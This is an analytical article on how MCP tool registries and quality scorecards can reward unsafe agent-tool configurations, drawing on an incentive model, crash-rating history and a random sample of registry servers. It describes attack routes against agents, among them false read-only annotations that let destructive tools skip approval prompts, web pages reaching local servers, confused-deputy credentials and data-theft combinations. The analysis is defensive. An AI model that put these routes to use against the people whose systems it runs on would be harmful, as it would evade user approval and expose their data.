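# How scorecards and registries can reward unsafe configurations of AI agent tools

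## Agent tools, registries and unsafe configurations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as reading files, querying a database or sending mail. Each action goes through an agent tool, often software written by someone other than the agent's maker. People and agents find these tools in registries, which are public catalogues that often sort tools by a quality score, a download count or a badge. A tool's configuration is the set of conditions under which it ships and runs, such as who may use it and what it may access. A tool's author chooses much of its configuration and wants the tool to rank well.

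Suppose a developer is about to list a tool for querying a company's sales database. The developer must decide whether the tool will run without a key from the user, whether it can change and delete records or only read them, and whether a person must confirm each write. Looser settings make the tool quicker to try and let it do more, but tighter settings limit the damage when the agent makes a mistake or an attacker tricks it.

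### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agent tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common interface between AI applications and outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through this standard. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a coding program. According to the MCP architecture documentation, the host opens a separate connection, called a client, for each server.

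The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, describes how a model uses a server's tools. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. The specification's examples include `get_weather`, which takes a location and returns the temperature, and `execute_sql`, which takes a database query and runs it. Both definitions have the same form, and apart from some optional labels, nothing in the format marks `execute_sql` as more dangerous.

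The model can call tools on its own initiative. Under the specification, there "should" always be a person able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement (which would be "must"), and an implementer may depart from it for good reason. An application that never asks anyone to approve a call can therefore still conform to the protocol.

Developers can install a server from GitHub's registry with a single click. If the server will run on the user's own machine, that click can download and run a program, so the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* require any client with one-click setup to show the exact command and wait for approval before running it.

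A skill is a simpler kind of tool. It is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. ClawHub's *MCP Best Practices*, a skill for people who build MCP servers, comes with a list of the jobs it suits and a one-line install command. *WebMCP Tool Annotations*, from another marketplace, skills.sh, begins with directions to fetch a live specification and run certain web searches before writing any code. Plain instructions like these have no password or running process of their own, so the agent follows them with whatever access it already has.

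### Whose permissions a server uses

A local server usually communicates over stdio (standard input and output). The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine and the two exchange lines of text. Unless someone has restricted it, the server runs with the client's privileges, so the sales-database tool, started this way on a laptop, could also open the user's photographs and private keys. The server takes its credentials from the environment, meaning values the user has set on that machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the official software kit's stdio connection "is not a sandbox".

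A client reaches a remote server over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes such a server as an independent process that can serve many clients. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents one example, a BigQuery server whose tools include one that fetches information about a dataset. Code on a remote machine has no direct access to the user's disk, and what it can reach depends on credentials. The user may grant the server an access token limited to certain scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar. Alternatively, the server may hold its own credentials and use them for every caller. The Agentic AI Foundation calls this the classic position of a "confused deputy", a program with wide powers that a caller with few rights can induce to act on the caller's behalf.

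However, a local server, such as one on a laptop, can also use HTTP, and may then be open to clients other than the one it was meant for.

### Who lists the tools, and who ranks them

The official MCP Registry opened in preview on 8 September 2025. In the launch announcement, its maintainers described its contents as "self-reported information" from the people who run the servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An entry gives a server's name, the location of its code or its web address, and how to start it. The code stays on package sites such as npm or Docker Hub. The registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, and its maintainers remove spam, malware and impersonations. The Model Context Protocol documentation leaves code scanning to others and calls the registry's data "deliberately unopinionated". The working group's charter of 8 April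 2026, also on the Model Context Protocol site, excludes ranking or choosing between servers from the group's scope.

Aggregators copy the official registry's entries, add their own data and rank the servers. The Model Context Protocol guide for aggregators mentions user ratings, download counts and security scan results as possible additions. Smithery, Glama and other services each score servers by their own rules. The maintainers intend host applications to use these catalogues instead of the official one, so an aggregator normally determines the order in which a user sees tools. Skills have separate marketplaces, including skills.sh and ClawHub, which has its own ranking.

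Published counts of MCP servers disagree, and most come from trade sites. The news site gentic.news reported 9,652 servers in the official registry on 24 May 2026. Digital Applied's *MCP Server Ecosystem Tracker* (2026), published a day later, reported about 2,000. The higher figure looks more likely, since Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026) reports more than 9,400 registered servers as of April. Digital Applied also reported 15,930 servers at the aggregator PulseMCP and about 7,300 at Smithery, another aggregator. The same server often appears in several catalogues. After removing duplicates across the major registries, Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026) reported 22,561 servers on 4 June 2026, about 36% of which had no category or only a loose one. Few people will read a list that long, so the sort order has considerable influence over what they install.

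### Six ways a configuration can be unsafe

A configuration is unsafe when it gives a tool more access, or puts fewer checks on it, than its task needs. This definition follows from least privilege, the old rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The relevant settings for agent tools fall into six groups, and the sales-database tool can be configured unsafely in each.

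- Authentication: the tool runs at a public web address and answers anyone who finds it. The Model Context Protocol authorization specification makes authorization optional, so a server with no login at all can still conform.
- Permissions: the tool only produces sales summaries, but it holds a token for every database the company has. The protocol's security guidance lists such catch-all scopes among common mistakes, along with bundling unrelated privileges "to preempt future prompts".
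- Network exposure: the developer runs the tool on a laptop, where it accepts connections from the whole office network instead of from that laptop alone.
- Approval prompts: the host lets the agent delete records without asking anyone.
- Isolation: the tool runs directly in the user's account, within reach of every file there, when a container holding one folder would have been enough.
- Version pinning: the start command fetches whatever version is newest. If an attacker takes over the author's account and publishes a poisoned update, the user runs it the next time the tool starts.

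Developers can expose a server to outside requests without meaning to. HashiCorp's *MCP server best practices* recommends running the server for Vault, the company's store for passwords and keys, only on the local machine, but a local address is not always enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in mcp-go, a library for building servers. Before version 0.56.0, the library did not check the host name in a request. A web page could point a host name it controlled at the user's own machine, reach a server listening there and invoke its tools. The servers' developers had assumed that only local software could connect.

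Pinning also has limits. The Model Context Protocol registry fixes the metadata of each published version, so a user can pin a local package to an exact version. But the operator of a remote server can replace the code behind the same address at any time, and the protocol also allows a server's list of tools to change.

The author does not control all six. The author largely decides the authentication, the permissions a tool requests and the suggested start command. The host mainly controls approval prompts, and the host or the user controls isolation. So the developer in the opening example cannot simply decide that every write will need approval, but can build a confirmation step into the server, or attach a label and hope that the host acts on it.

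The phrase "than its task needs" is the most important part of the definition, as a public weather tool with no login shows. The tool returns information that anyone may have and stores nothing about its callers, so a password would protect nobody's data. Under the definition it is safe, even though the HTTP specification recommends authentication for all connections. The protocol separately requires every server to limit how often people call it. The tool would no longer be safe if it began to save users' home addresses, or if it shipped as a local program that could read the whole disk. A scorecard that deducted points for every missing login would mark down the harmless version and could miss the unsafe local one.

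The other case is a tool that runs any command the agent gives it, inside a sealed container with no network, no credentials and only the files needed for the job. Running arbitrary commands is the tool's task, and the container limits what those commands can reach, but on a list of capabilities it looks like the most dangerous tool in any registry. The same tool becomes unsafe, with no change to its code, if the container is given an open network connection and a folder of customer records. The settings have to be judged together and against the tool's purpose, which a registry's crawler may be unable to observe.

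Even a score based on a full inspection of one server cannot capture the risks of using that server with others. The programmer Simon Willison calls three capabilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' post on tool annotations applies this idea to sessions in which a user combines several servers. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with one that can post to the web.

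### Annotations and approval prompts

An annotation is a label that a tool's author attaches to describe how the tool behaves. The protocol has had four of these labels since March 2025. The maintainers' post lists each label's default value and how a client might use it.

| Annotation | What it declares when true | Default if missing | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt |
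| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn before running it |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True | Treat its output with suspicion |

By default, a tool with no annotations is treated as one that may change or destroy data, do further harm if called again, and bring in content from strangers. Annotations cannot make a tool look worse than this, but they can make it look safer, even when they are false. A server can declare itself read-only and then delete files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The Model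 Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, documentation for C# programmers, goes further and says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

Some widely used clients use the labels to determine when to ask the user for confirmation. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT's developer mode respects `readOnlyHint`, treats any tool without it as a write action, and by default requires confirmation for writes. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, gained a similar mode in July 2026, which runs tools that their servers label read-only and asks about the others. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that before this, people whose servers mixed searches with changes either put up with constant prompts for harmless reads or silenced prompts for writes they wanted to review. OpenAI also warns developers that the labels do not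 replace authorization or confirmation in the server itself.

Approval prompts annoy people, so a read-only label that can prevent them is valuable to a tool's author. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, developers complained that ChatGPT was asking for approval on every call to tools they had marked read-only, and one called the clicking "really tedious". A few forum posts are thin evidence, but the protocol's maintainers also report that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. The label can also make tools run faster, whether or not it is accurate. Vaughan notes that Codex CLI runs tools marked read-only in parallel, and hopes the gain will persuade more authors to add labels, which many servers still lack.

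A false label works only if the client trusts the server that supplies it, and in practice clients are less strict about trust than the rule. According to the maintainers, most clients treat any installed server as trusted and draw no further distinctions. A high place in a registry can therefore bring a server users, many of whose clients will rely on its labels to decide which actions need no approval.

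## How a score can worsen what it does not measure

The worry about scorecards rests on four premises and a conclusion, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Rankings steer choices. A fair test would move a tool up or down a list without changing the tool, then compare how many people install it.
2. Scores count what outsiders can see, such as a description, a download count or the result of a test call. Anyone can check this by reading the published scoring rules.
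3. What outsiders can see is a poor guide to safety. Testing this means inspecting a sample of tools in depth and comparing the findings with their scores.
4. Developers adjust their tools to raise their scores. The best evidence would be a change in a scoring rule, followed by a change in configurations among the tools it covers and no such change elsewhere.
5. Therefore the tools in use become less safe. Repeated surveys of running servers, weighted by how many people use each one, could show this.

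The conclusion does not follow from the four premises. Developers could respond to a score by writing better descriptions without changing their security. All four premises would then be true, and nobody would be less safe. The argument lacks an explanation of how the score affects safety settings, and people who worry about scorecards have at least four different effects in mind.

### Neglect, penalty, adverse selection and manipulation

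Take the sales-database tool again, and suppose that it now requires a key from each user.

If a registry scores only tool descriptions, the access that a tool's token grants does not affect the score. A developer spends the week rewriting descriptions and never gets round to issuing a narrower token, so the tool can still open every database in the company. The developer neglects safety because the score gives it no weight.

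Suppose the registry's crawler makes a test call without a key and lowers the tool's score when the call fails. This penalizes the developer for choosing the safer setting, which is to require a key. The developer can regain the points by dropping the requirement. Smithery's treatment of optional credentials may be a real example.

Adverse selection concerns who seeks a rating. If a registry gives a badge to anyone who fills in a form and pays a fee, a well-known company may not bother to apply, while an unknown firm with a carelessly configured tool has much to gain. Badge holders can then be less trustworthy on average than firms without the badge, as happened with the web privacy seal TRUSTe. This can occur without any developer changing a tool's settings.

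Manipulation means raising a score without changing the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a developer might run a script that downloads their tool ten thousand times. The inflated count doesn't change how safe the tool is, but it may draw users away from a safer rival.

Only penalty gives a developer a reason to remove an existing protection. Under neglect, the developer may stop maintaining the key, but deleting it would not raise the score. Adverse selection and manipulation change which tools people install, so auditing the same tool every month would not detect either.

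### The multitask model

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay for a job when only part of it can be measured. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the exam instead. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

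A small version of the model applies to a developer and a scorecard. The developer chooses two changes to a tool, a₁ in the quality of its description and a₂ in its access control. Each is measured from the level the developer would choose if there were no score, so either can be negative. The changes cost the developer (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so doubling a change quadruples its cost, and changing one does not affect the cost of changing the other.

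The score changes by s₁a₁ + s₂a₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the points for each unit of change. Each point is worth b to the developer in extra users or income. The developer therefore maximises

b(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂) − (a₁² + a₂²)/2

and the best choice is a₁ = b·s₁ and a₂ = b·s₂. In other words, the developer changes each feature in proportion to the points it brings. If a unit of description is really worth v₁ and a unit of access control v₂, the tool's true value changes by b(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂).

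Suppose that access control is worth twice as much as description, so v = (1, 2).

| Points for description and access control | Change in description | Change in access control | Change in true value | Cosine between s and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +b | +2b | +5b | 1 |
| (1, 0) | +b | 0 | +b | 0.45 |
| (1, −0.5) | +b | −0.5b | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75) | +b | −0.75b | −0.5b | −0.18 |

A score that counts only the description improves the tool here, because the description gets better and access control stays the same. With a penalty of half a point, the developer weakens access control just enough to cancel the better description. With a penalty of three-quarters of a point, access control loses 1.5b while the description gains only b, so the tool is worse than it would have been with no score.

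Any penalty, however small, makes the tool less safe. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the tool's overall value would still rise by 0.5b, but the developer would be trading some access control for a better description. The value of b determines only the size of the effect. It is zero if rankings influence nobody, and then the developer changes nothing. A badly built score does more damage in a registry whose rankings influence many people than in one that few people use.

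The last column is a measure of distortion. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) reports that the economist George Baker proposed it in 2000 and 2002. If s and v are drawn as arrows, the measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the score points away from what users need.

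Budde shows that the square of the cosine is the share of the greatest possible gain that a measure can deliver when the employer sets the best bonus, leaving risk aside. For the description-only score, that share is one fifth. The ideal changes, (1, 2), are worth 5 and cost 2.5, a net gain of 2.5. The description-only score does best at b = 1, where it yields a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, a net gain of 0.5. Squaring removes the minus sign, which is harmless in Budde's setting because an employer with only a backward measure could attach a negative bonus to it. The sign matters for a scorecard because users of a registry are unlikely to look for the lowest-ranked tools.

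### When description and security compete for time

Neglecting access control did no harm in the table because the cost formula let the developer improve the description without doing less work on access control. If the developer has a fixed number of hours, every extra hour on the description comes out of access control, so a₂ = −a₁. The cost becomes a₁², and under the description-only score the developer's best choice is a₁ = b/2. The description gains b/2 and access control loses b/2. Since access control is worth twice as much, the tool's true value falls by 0.5b, whereas the same score raised it by b when the two kinds of work were independent.

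The cosine is 0.45 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Budde shows that it is a reliable guide only when tasks are independent and equally difficult. In general, a score should be judged by whether it directs the developer's effort in the right direction, which depends on the difficulty of each task as well as the points it earns.

Most real cases probably lie between full independence and a fixed number of hours. Adding a term k·a₁a₂ to the original cost, with k between −1 and 1, covers them. Under the description-only score, the developer sets a₂ = −k·a₁, and true value changes by b(1 − 2k)/(1 − k²). The score therefore lowers true value when k exceeds one half, which means each unit of work on the description displaces more than half a unit of access control. If k is negative, the two kinds of work help each other, and access control improves even though it is not scored.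 For example, a developer who has to describe exactly what a tool can delete might notice that the tool does not need to delete anything.

Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a home-remodelling contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail cannot. They concluded that if the measured and unmeasured parts of the job compete for the contractor's effort, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

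Field studies suggest that such competition is real. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues) describes an experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories in which a piece-rate bonus raised quantity at the expense of quality. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) examines American nursing homes after the government began to publish report cards on them. Scores rose on the reported dimensions of quality and fell on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources behind quality, which suggests that they had shifted existing effort to the reported dimensions. Demand also became sensitive to the published measures, so the first premise held in that market too.

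### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Unlike the law, the argument about scorecards concerns the safety of the tools rather than the reliability of the measure.

A score can encourage developers to make their tools less safe while staying accurate. If a crawler marks down tools that require a key, developers can raise their scores by removing that requirement. The score can still be accurate, because the description really is better and the tool really does answer without a key. Faked downloads, by contrast, ruin the download count as a measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, without loosening a setting on any tool. Showing that a score no longer predicts quality is therefore not enough to show that developers have made their tools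 less safe.

### Crash ratings that covered one side of the car

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US auto insurers, introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only a quarter of its width. IIHS scored only the driver's side for several years before adding the passenger side. It started with the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles after the test began, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good rating.

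In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed at the level of a good rating. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The structure pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the passenger's door opened. The difference was 10 inches in the Nissan Rogue. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, the study behind these tests, Mueller and Nolan (2016) identified greater structural intrusion as the main reason for the different ratings.

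These tests compared two sides of the same car, so they cannot show that the passenger's side had become weaker than it was before 2012. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's side, which would explain some of the gap regardless of ratings. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

A smaller check makes it more likely that the ratings were responsible. IIHS also ran its older moderate-overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of two of the SUVs and found little difference between the sides, though two vehicles are a very small sample. One was the RAV4, which did well in this test despite having the worst result in the small-overlap test on the unscored passenger side. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller pointed out that countries where the driver sits on the right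 run the moderate-overlap test on the other side, which gives global manufacturers a reason to protect both. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so that reason did not apply to it.

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and made an acceptable or good result a condition of its top award for 2018. In the first group of 13 midsize cars, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). This is not a before-and-after comparison, because midsize cars are not small SUVs. However, Mueller thought some manufacturers had paid attention when IIHS said in 2016 that it might start rating that side. By March 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

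The back seat has a similar history. The moderate-overlap test had used a single dummy, in the driver's seat, since 1995. In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, belted people in the back faced a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in front. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* explains that the gap arose because restraint technology had improved only in the front, not because the back had become less safe. IIHS added a rear dummy in 2022. Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) recounts that the Hyundai Sonata got the lowest possible rating in 2023 entirely because of its back seat. Hyundai made structural changes and fitted rear belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then give a little, and the 2025 model got the highest rating.

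This is good evidence that producers adjust to a score and can neglect unscored parts for decades. It shows the milder form of neglect, in which the scored part improves and the unscored part stays the same. No carmaker gained points by weakening the passenger's side, so we cannot use crash ratings to estimate how strongly developers respond to a penalty.

### Pride, filters and partial scores

Many developers would keep a login requirement out of professional pride, whatever it did to their ranking. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, so teachers teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus for it. In the model above, pride is already part of the normal level. Suppose that each unit of access control gives the developer a fixed amount of satisfaction. A prouder developer then starts from a higher level, but a penalty of three-quarters of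 a point still lowers it by 0.75b. Pride fully protects a setting only if it makes the developer refuse to weaken that setting, whatever the effect on their ranking.

Pride in unmeasured work can still offset a lopsided measure if someone selects people who have it. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers who lean towards the poorly measured parts of the job. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) likewise finds that such a manager lets a firm use stronger profit incentives without distorting how resources are divided. But an open registry does not select developers the way a firm selects managers, since it lists nearly anyone who publishes a tool. If its score penalizes requiring a login, developers who refuse to drop the login will also rank below those who drop it.

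Another objection is that buyers use scores only to rule out tools below some mark, then choose among the rest on other grounds. Points above the mark would then be worth nothing, so a secure tool with points to spare could keep its login and still pass. IIHS awards work somewhat like this, since a car must reach a set rating on every test. Among the models that narrowly missed the 2021 awards, IIHS counted only five that fell short on crash protection, all because they lacked a good passenger-side rating. Their makers had a clear reason to improve that side, while makers already past the mark could gain nothing more from the award.

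A filter therefore concentrates the incentive at the cutoff instead of removing it. If adding a login would push a tool just below the cutoff, the penalty is larger than under a smooth ranking, because the tool loses all the traffic that comes through the filter at once. In a catalogue of thousands of servers, hundreds may pass the filter, and if the registry then sorts them by the same score, points above the cutoff still affect their rank.

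The objection that a partial score can be better than no score is partly right. In the model, the description-only score raised true value by b. Crash ratings also support the objection. After adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated good on the driver-side small-overlap test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Passengers would not have been better off if IIHS had waited until it could test both sides.

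A score can also help buyers choose even when producers improve only while they are being scored. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on nursing-home inspections, reports that homes improved in several core areas for the inspection and lost nearly all of the improvement as soon as it was over. The ratings probably overstated how good the homes were, but they still predicted which homes were better.

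In both examples, making the product safer does not lower the score. When it does, whether the score is better than no score depends on how much the safer setting matters. If access control matters twice as much as description, a penalty of half a point cancels the score's benefit. If access control mattered ten times as much, as it might for a tool that can delete a company's sales records, a penalty of a tenth of a point would cancel it.

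## What tool scorecards count and how developers respond

The second premise is that scores count what outsiders can see. This is easy to test for Archestra, Arcade, Glama and ToolRank because they publish their scoring rules. Smithery doesn't publish its weights, so most of what developers know about its score comes from guides by other developers.

### The published rules

Archestra scores close to 900 MCP servers on a scale of 0 to 100. Chi, in *How the Archestra MCP server quality score works*, sets out the formula. Up to 40 points are for protocol features:

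- 8 each for tools and for resources, which are data the agent can read
- 5 each for prompts, which are reusable templates, and for sampling, which lets the server ask the model for text
- 4 for each of the two transports, stdio and HTTP
- 3 each for logging and for roots, which tell the server which folders to work in
- 2 for OAuth, the usual way for a user to give a remote program limited access

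GitHub metrics, documentation and code quality are worth up to 20 points each. A project with more than 1,000 stars gets the full 10 points for stars, and one with fewer than ten gets none. The other 10 GitHub points come from having several contributors and an active list of issues. The code-quality score has some bearing on safety because servers lose points for depending on many obscure packages, which attackers can exploit.

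Arcade, which builds agent tools for businesses, runs a scorecard called ToolBench that has separate rules for local and remote servers. As of June 2026, security counted for 30% of a remote server's score and nothing for a local one (*How We Score Every MCP Server*). The rules in force in November lower the remote share to 20% when ToolBench can read the server's list of tools (*How ToolBench scores MCP servers*). ToolBench scores security through live tests of the login, such as whether the server challenges a caller who has no credentials.

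Glama grades how well a server describes itself to agents. Its *Server Quality Checklist* scores each tool from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clarity of purpose and disclosure of side effects. The server's definition score is 60% of its tools' average score plus 40% of the lowest tool's score. On a server with ten tools, raising the worst tool's score by one point adds 0.46, as long as it remains the worst, while the same improvement to any other tool adds 0.06.

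Glama also checks for security problems by running each open-source server in a sandbox and watching for signs such as reading private keys the tool doesn't need. It sends findings it classes as malicious to a reviewer, who may remove the server, and shows those it classes as risky on the server's page. Neither kind of finding enters the quality formula, although the checklist for authors describes Glama's badge as communicating "safety".

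ToolRank, a smaller project, scores only tool definitions. Its four dimensions measure whether agents can find a tool, understand it, fill in its inputs correctly and read its description efficiently.

| Scorecard | What earns the points | Weight on security |
|---|---|---|
| Archestra | Protocol features 40%, GitHub metrics 20%, documentation 20%, code quality 20% | 2 points for OAuth, and some of the code-quality points |
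| ToolBench, local servers | Tool definitions 50%, maintenance 30%, protocol 20% | None |
| ToolBench, remote servers | Tool definitions 30%, protocol 30%, maintenance 20% | 20%, or 30% if the tool list is unreadable |
| Glama | Tool definitions 70%, coherence of the set of tools 30% | None, with findings shown separately |
| ToolRank | Clarity 35%, findability 25%, precision 25%, efficiency 15% | None |

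The table supports the second premise and shows that neglect is normal. If the developer of the sales-database tool replaces a token that grants access to every database with one that grants access to a single database, the tool earns no points for the change under any of these formulas.

One of Glama's rules might go further and penalise a safer choice. Completeness makes up a quarter of the coherence score and 7.5% of the overall score, and Glama explains it with the question "are there gaps in the tool surface?" A sales-database server that can read records but not change or delete them could lose points here, even if its developer left those functions out on purpose. Losing two of the five points for completeness would lower the overall score by 0.15, on a scale where 0.5 separates an A from a B. Glama does not say whether a deliberate omission counts as a gap.

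The scorecards also disagree with one another. Archestra gives up to 11 points for sampling, roots and logging. ToolBench deducts points from servers that rely on these features, because the July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates them.

### One tool under two sets of rules

Suppose the sales-database server offers one tool over stdio. Under Archestra's rules, it gets 8 points for the tool and 4 for stdio, or 12 of the 40 protocol points. The developer then adds every other feature on the list except OAuth. The protocol score rises to the maximum of 40, because the listed parts add up to 42. Assuming Archestra stops counting at 40, adding OAuth login then would earn no more points.

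Most of those 28 extra points have little to do with danger. A prompt template gives the server no new power over the database, and a server that can only read records gets the same 8 points for tools as one that can delete them. The exception is HTTP, which earns 4 points and may let other programs on the network reach the server. OAuth, which would control who gets in, earns 2, but Archestra does not lower an HTTP server's score for adding it.

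On ToolBench, a local server that supports only stdio can get at most 50 out of 100 for protocol. Protocol is a fifth of the local score, so the cap lowers the overall score by up to 10 points. A server that was perfect in every other way would still get 90, the lowest score that earns an A+. A server that would get 85 (an A) with full marks for protocol would drop to 75 (a B).

Arcade says it applies the cap because hosted applications cannot connect to stdio servers. A stdio server can normally read the user's files, so the cap is not a penalty for safety. A developer who moves the tool to a remote machine to regain the 10 points removes that risk, but may make the sales database reachable from the internet.

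Remote servers can score well on ToolBench with no security. Under the June rules, a server with zero for security and full marks for everything else would get 70, which is a B. Few servers would score that high, because the marks for support depended partly on compliance certificates and service guarantees. Under the November rules, every remote server gets the same neutral mark for maintenance, but Arcade doesn't say what it is. If that mark is 50, a server with no security could again get at most 70. A server with perfect security could reach 85 even if its login prevented ToolBench from reading the tool list, so ToolBench rewards remote servers for requiring a login.

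Archestra does not present its score as a measure of safety. Chi calls it "a filter for triage, not a safety stamp" and recommends an independent review even for a server that scores 95. However, Archestra's *MCP Catalog & Trust Score* shows users the same kind of rating under the name "Trust Score", and a user who sees only the number could easily think it measures more than implementation quality.

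### Points for labels that may be false

Some directories give credit for annotations. ToolBench counts them towards its protocol score. MCPBundles, another directory, says a tool with a filled-in read-only label will outscore the same tool with no labels.

A scanner can check whether a label is present by reading the list of tools. Checking whether the label is true requires running the tool and watching what it changes, which may require an account and data that can be put at risk. A tool that deletes customer records can therefore have a read-only label and receive the same points as a correctly labeled tool. Glama is in the best position to catch this because it already runs servers in a sandbox, but its description of the process mentions only recording the labels as declared.

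Leaving the labels off is the cautious choice, because the protocol treats unlabeled tools as dangerous by default. Developers who add accurate labels to improve their score spare users pointless prompts without removing any protection, but if they carelessly paste the same labels onto every tool, some dangerous actions may run without anyone being asked to approve them.

The sample code in mcp.directory's *smithery-mcp-deployment*, a guide to getting a high score on Smithery, marks its tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and closed to outside parties. These are the most reassuring values for the four labels. Comments in the code explain what each label means, but a developer could easily copy the block unchanged and would still get the points.

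Anthropic's review criteria for tools set a stricter condition. Every tool must be labeled read-only if it only reads data, or destructive if it modifies or deletes data. A false label then at least breaks the rule, though a reviewer still has to notice it.

### A random draw of 400 servers

Most surveys of MCP servers start from popular or curated lists, which tend to contain better-maintained servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, avoided this bias by drawing 400 servers at random in August 2026. The sample came from 7,258 active servers in the official registry that run locally over stdio and are distributed through npm. Afsar launched each server once, without credentials or repairs.

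Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) started and answered. Of the rest, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two had no package to download. The servers that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, two-thirds of the servers worked and 41.5% of the tools had no annotations.

Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. An earlier run found four servers among 214 that annotated only some of their tools, so such servers probably exist but are rare.

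This pattern suggests that people decide about annotations once per project instead of tool by tool. A template, a coding assistant or a developer seeking full marks from a scorecard would each produce it. A conscientious developer would also label every tool, so the pattern does not show that the labels are false. Afsar did not compare the labels with the tools' behaviour.

The 122 servers without labels are evidence that developers don't respond strongly to scores. Adding labels takes a few lines of code and, according to one guide, adds 20 points to a server's Smithery score, yet nearly two-thirds of the sampled servers lack them. Some developers may never have heard of the scorecards, which is also a reason to doubt that scores influence the typical developer much. Developers of the most-used servers may pay more attention, but a random sample includes few of them.

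Missing credentials appear to keep relatively few servers off a scanner's list. About one in eight sampled servers would not start without credentials, while nearly three times as many were broken. But the 195 that started include some that need no credentials and others that need them only when the agent calls a tool. Local npm servers also made up less than a third of the registry, and Afsar tested no remote servers, where a missing login matters most.

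### The points for optional settings on Smithery

Smithery comes closest to penalising servers for requiring a login, if the developers' guides are right. When a user connects to a server through Smithery, a form asks for settings such as an API key (a password that one program uses to identify itself to another). According to the guides, a server gets 15 points if every field on that form is optional, and 10 for providing a configuration schema (a machine-readable description of the fields).

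SkillsMP's *optimizing-smithery-score* and the mcp.directory guide agree on those two figures and on little else.

| Item | mcp.directory | SkillsMP |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | 25 | 14 |
| Annotations | 20 | 9 |
| Prompts | 15 | 5 |
| Icon | 10 | 7 |
| All settings optional | 15 | 15 |
| Configuration schema | 10, in place of the 15 | 10, in addition to the 15 |
| Highest possible total | 90 | Categories add up to 140 on a 100-point scale |

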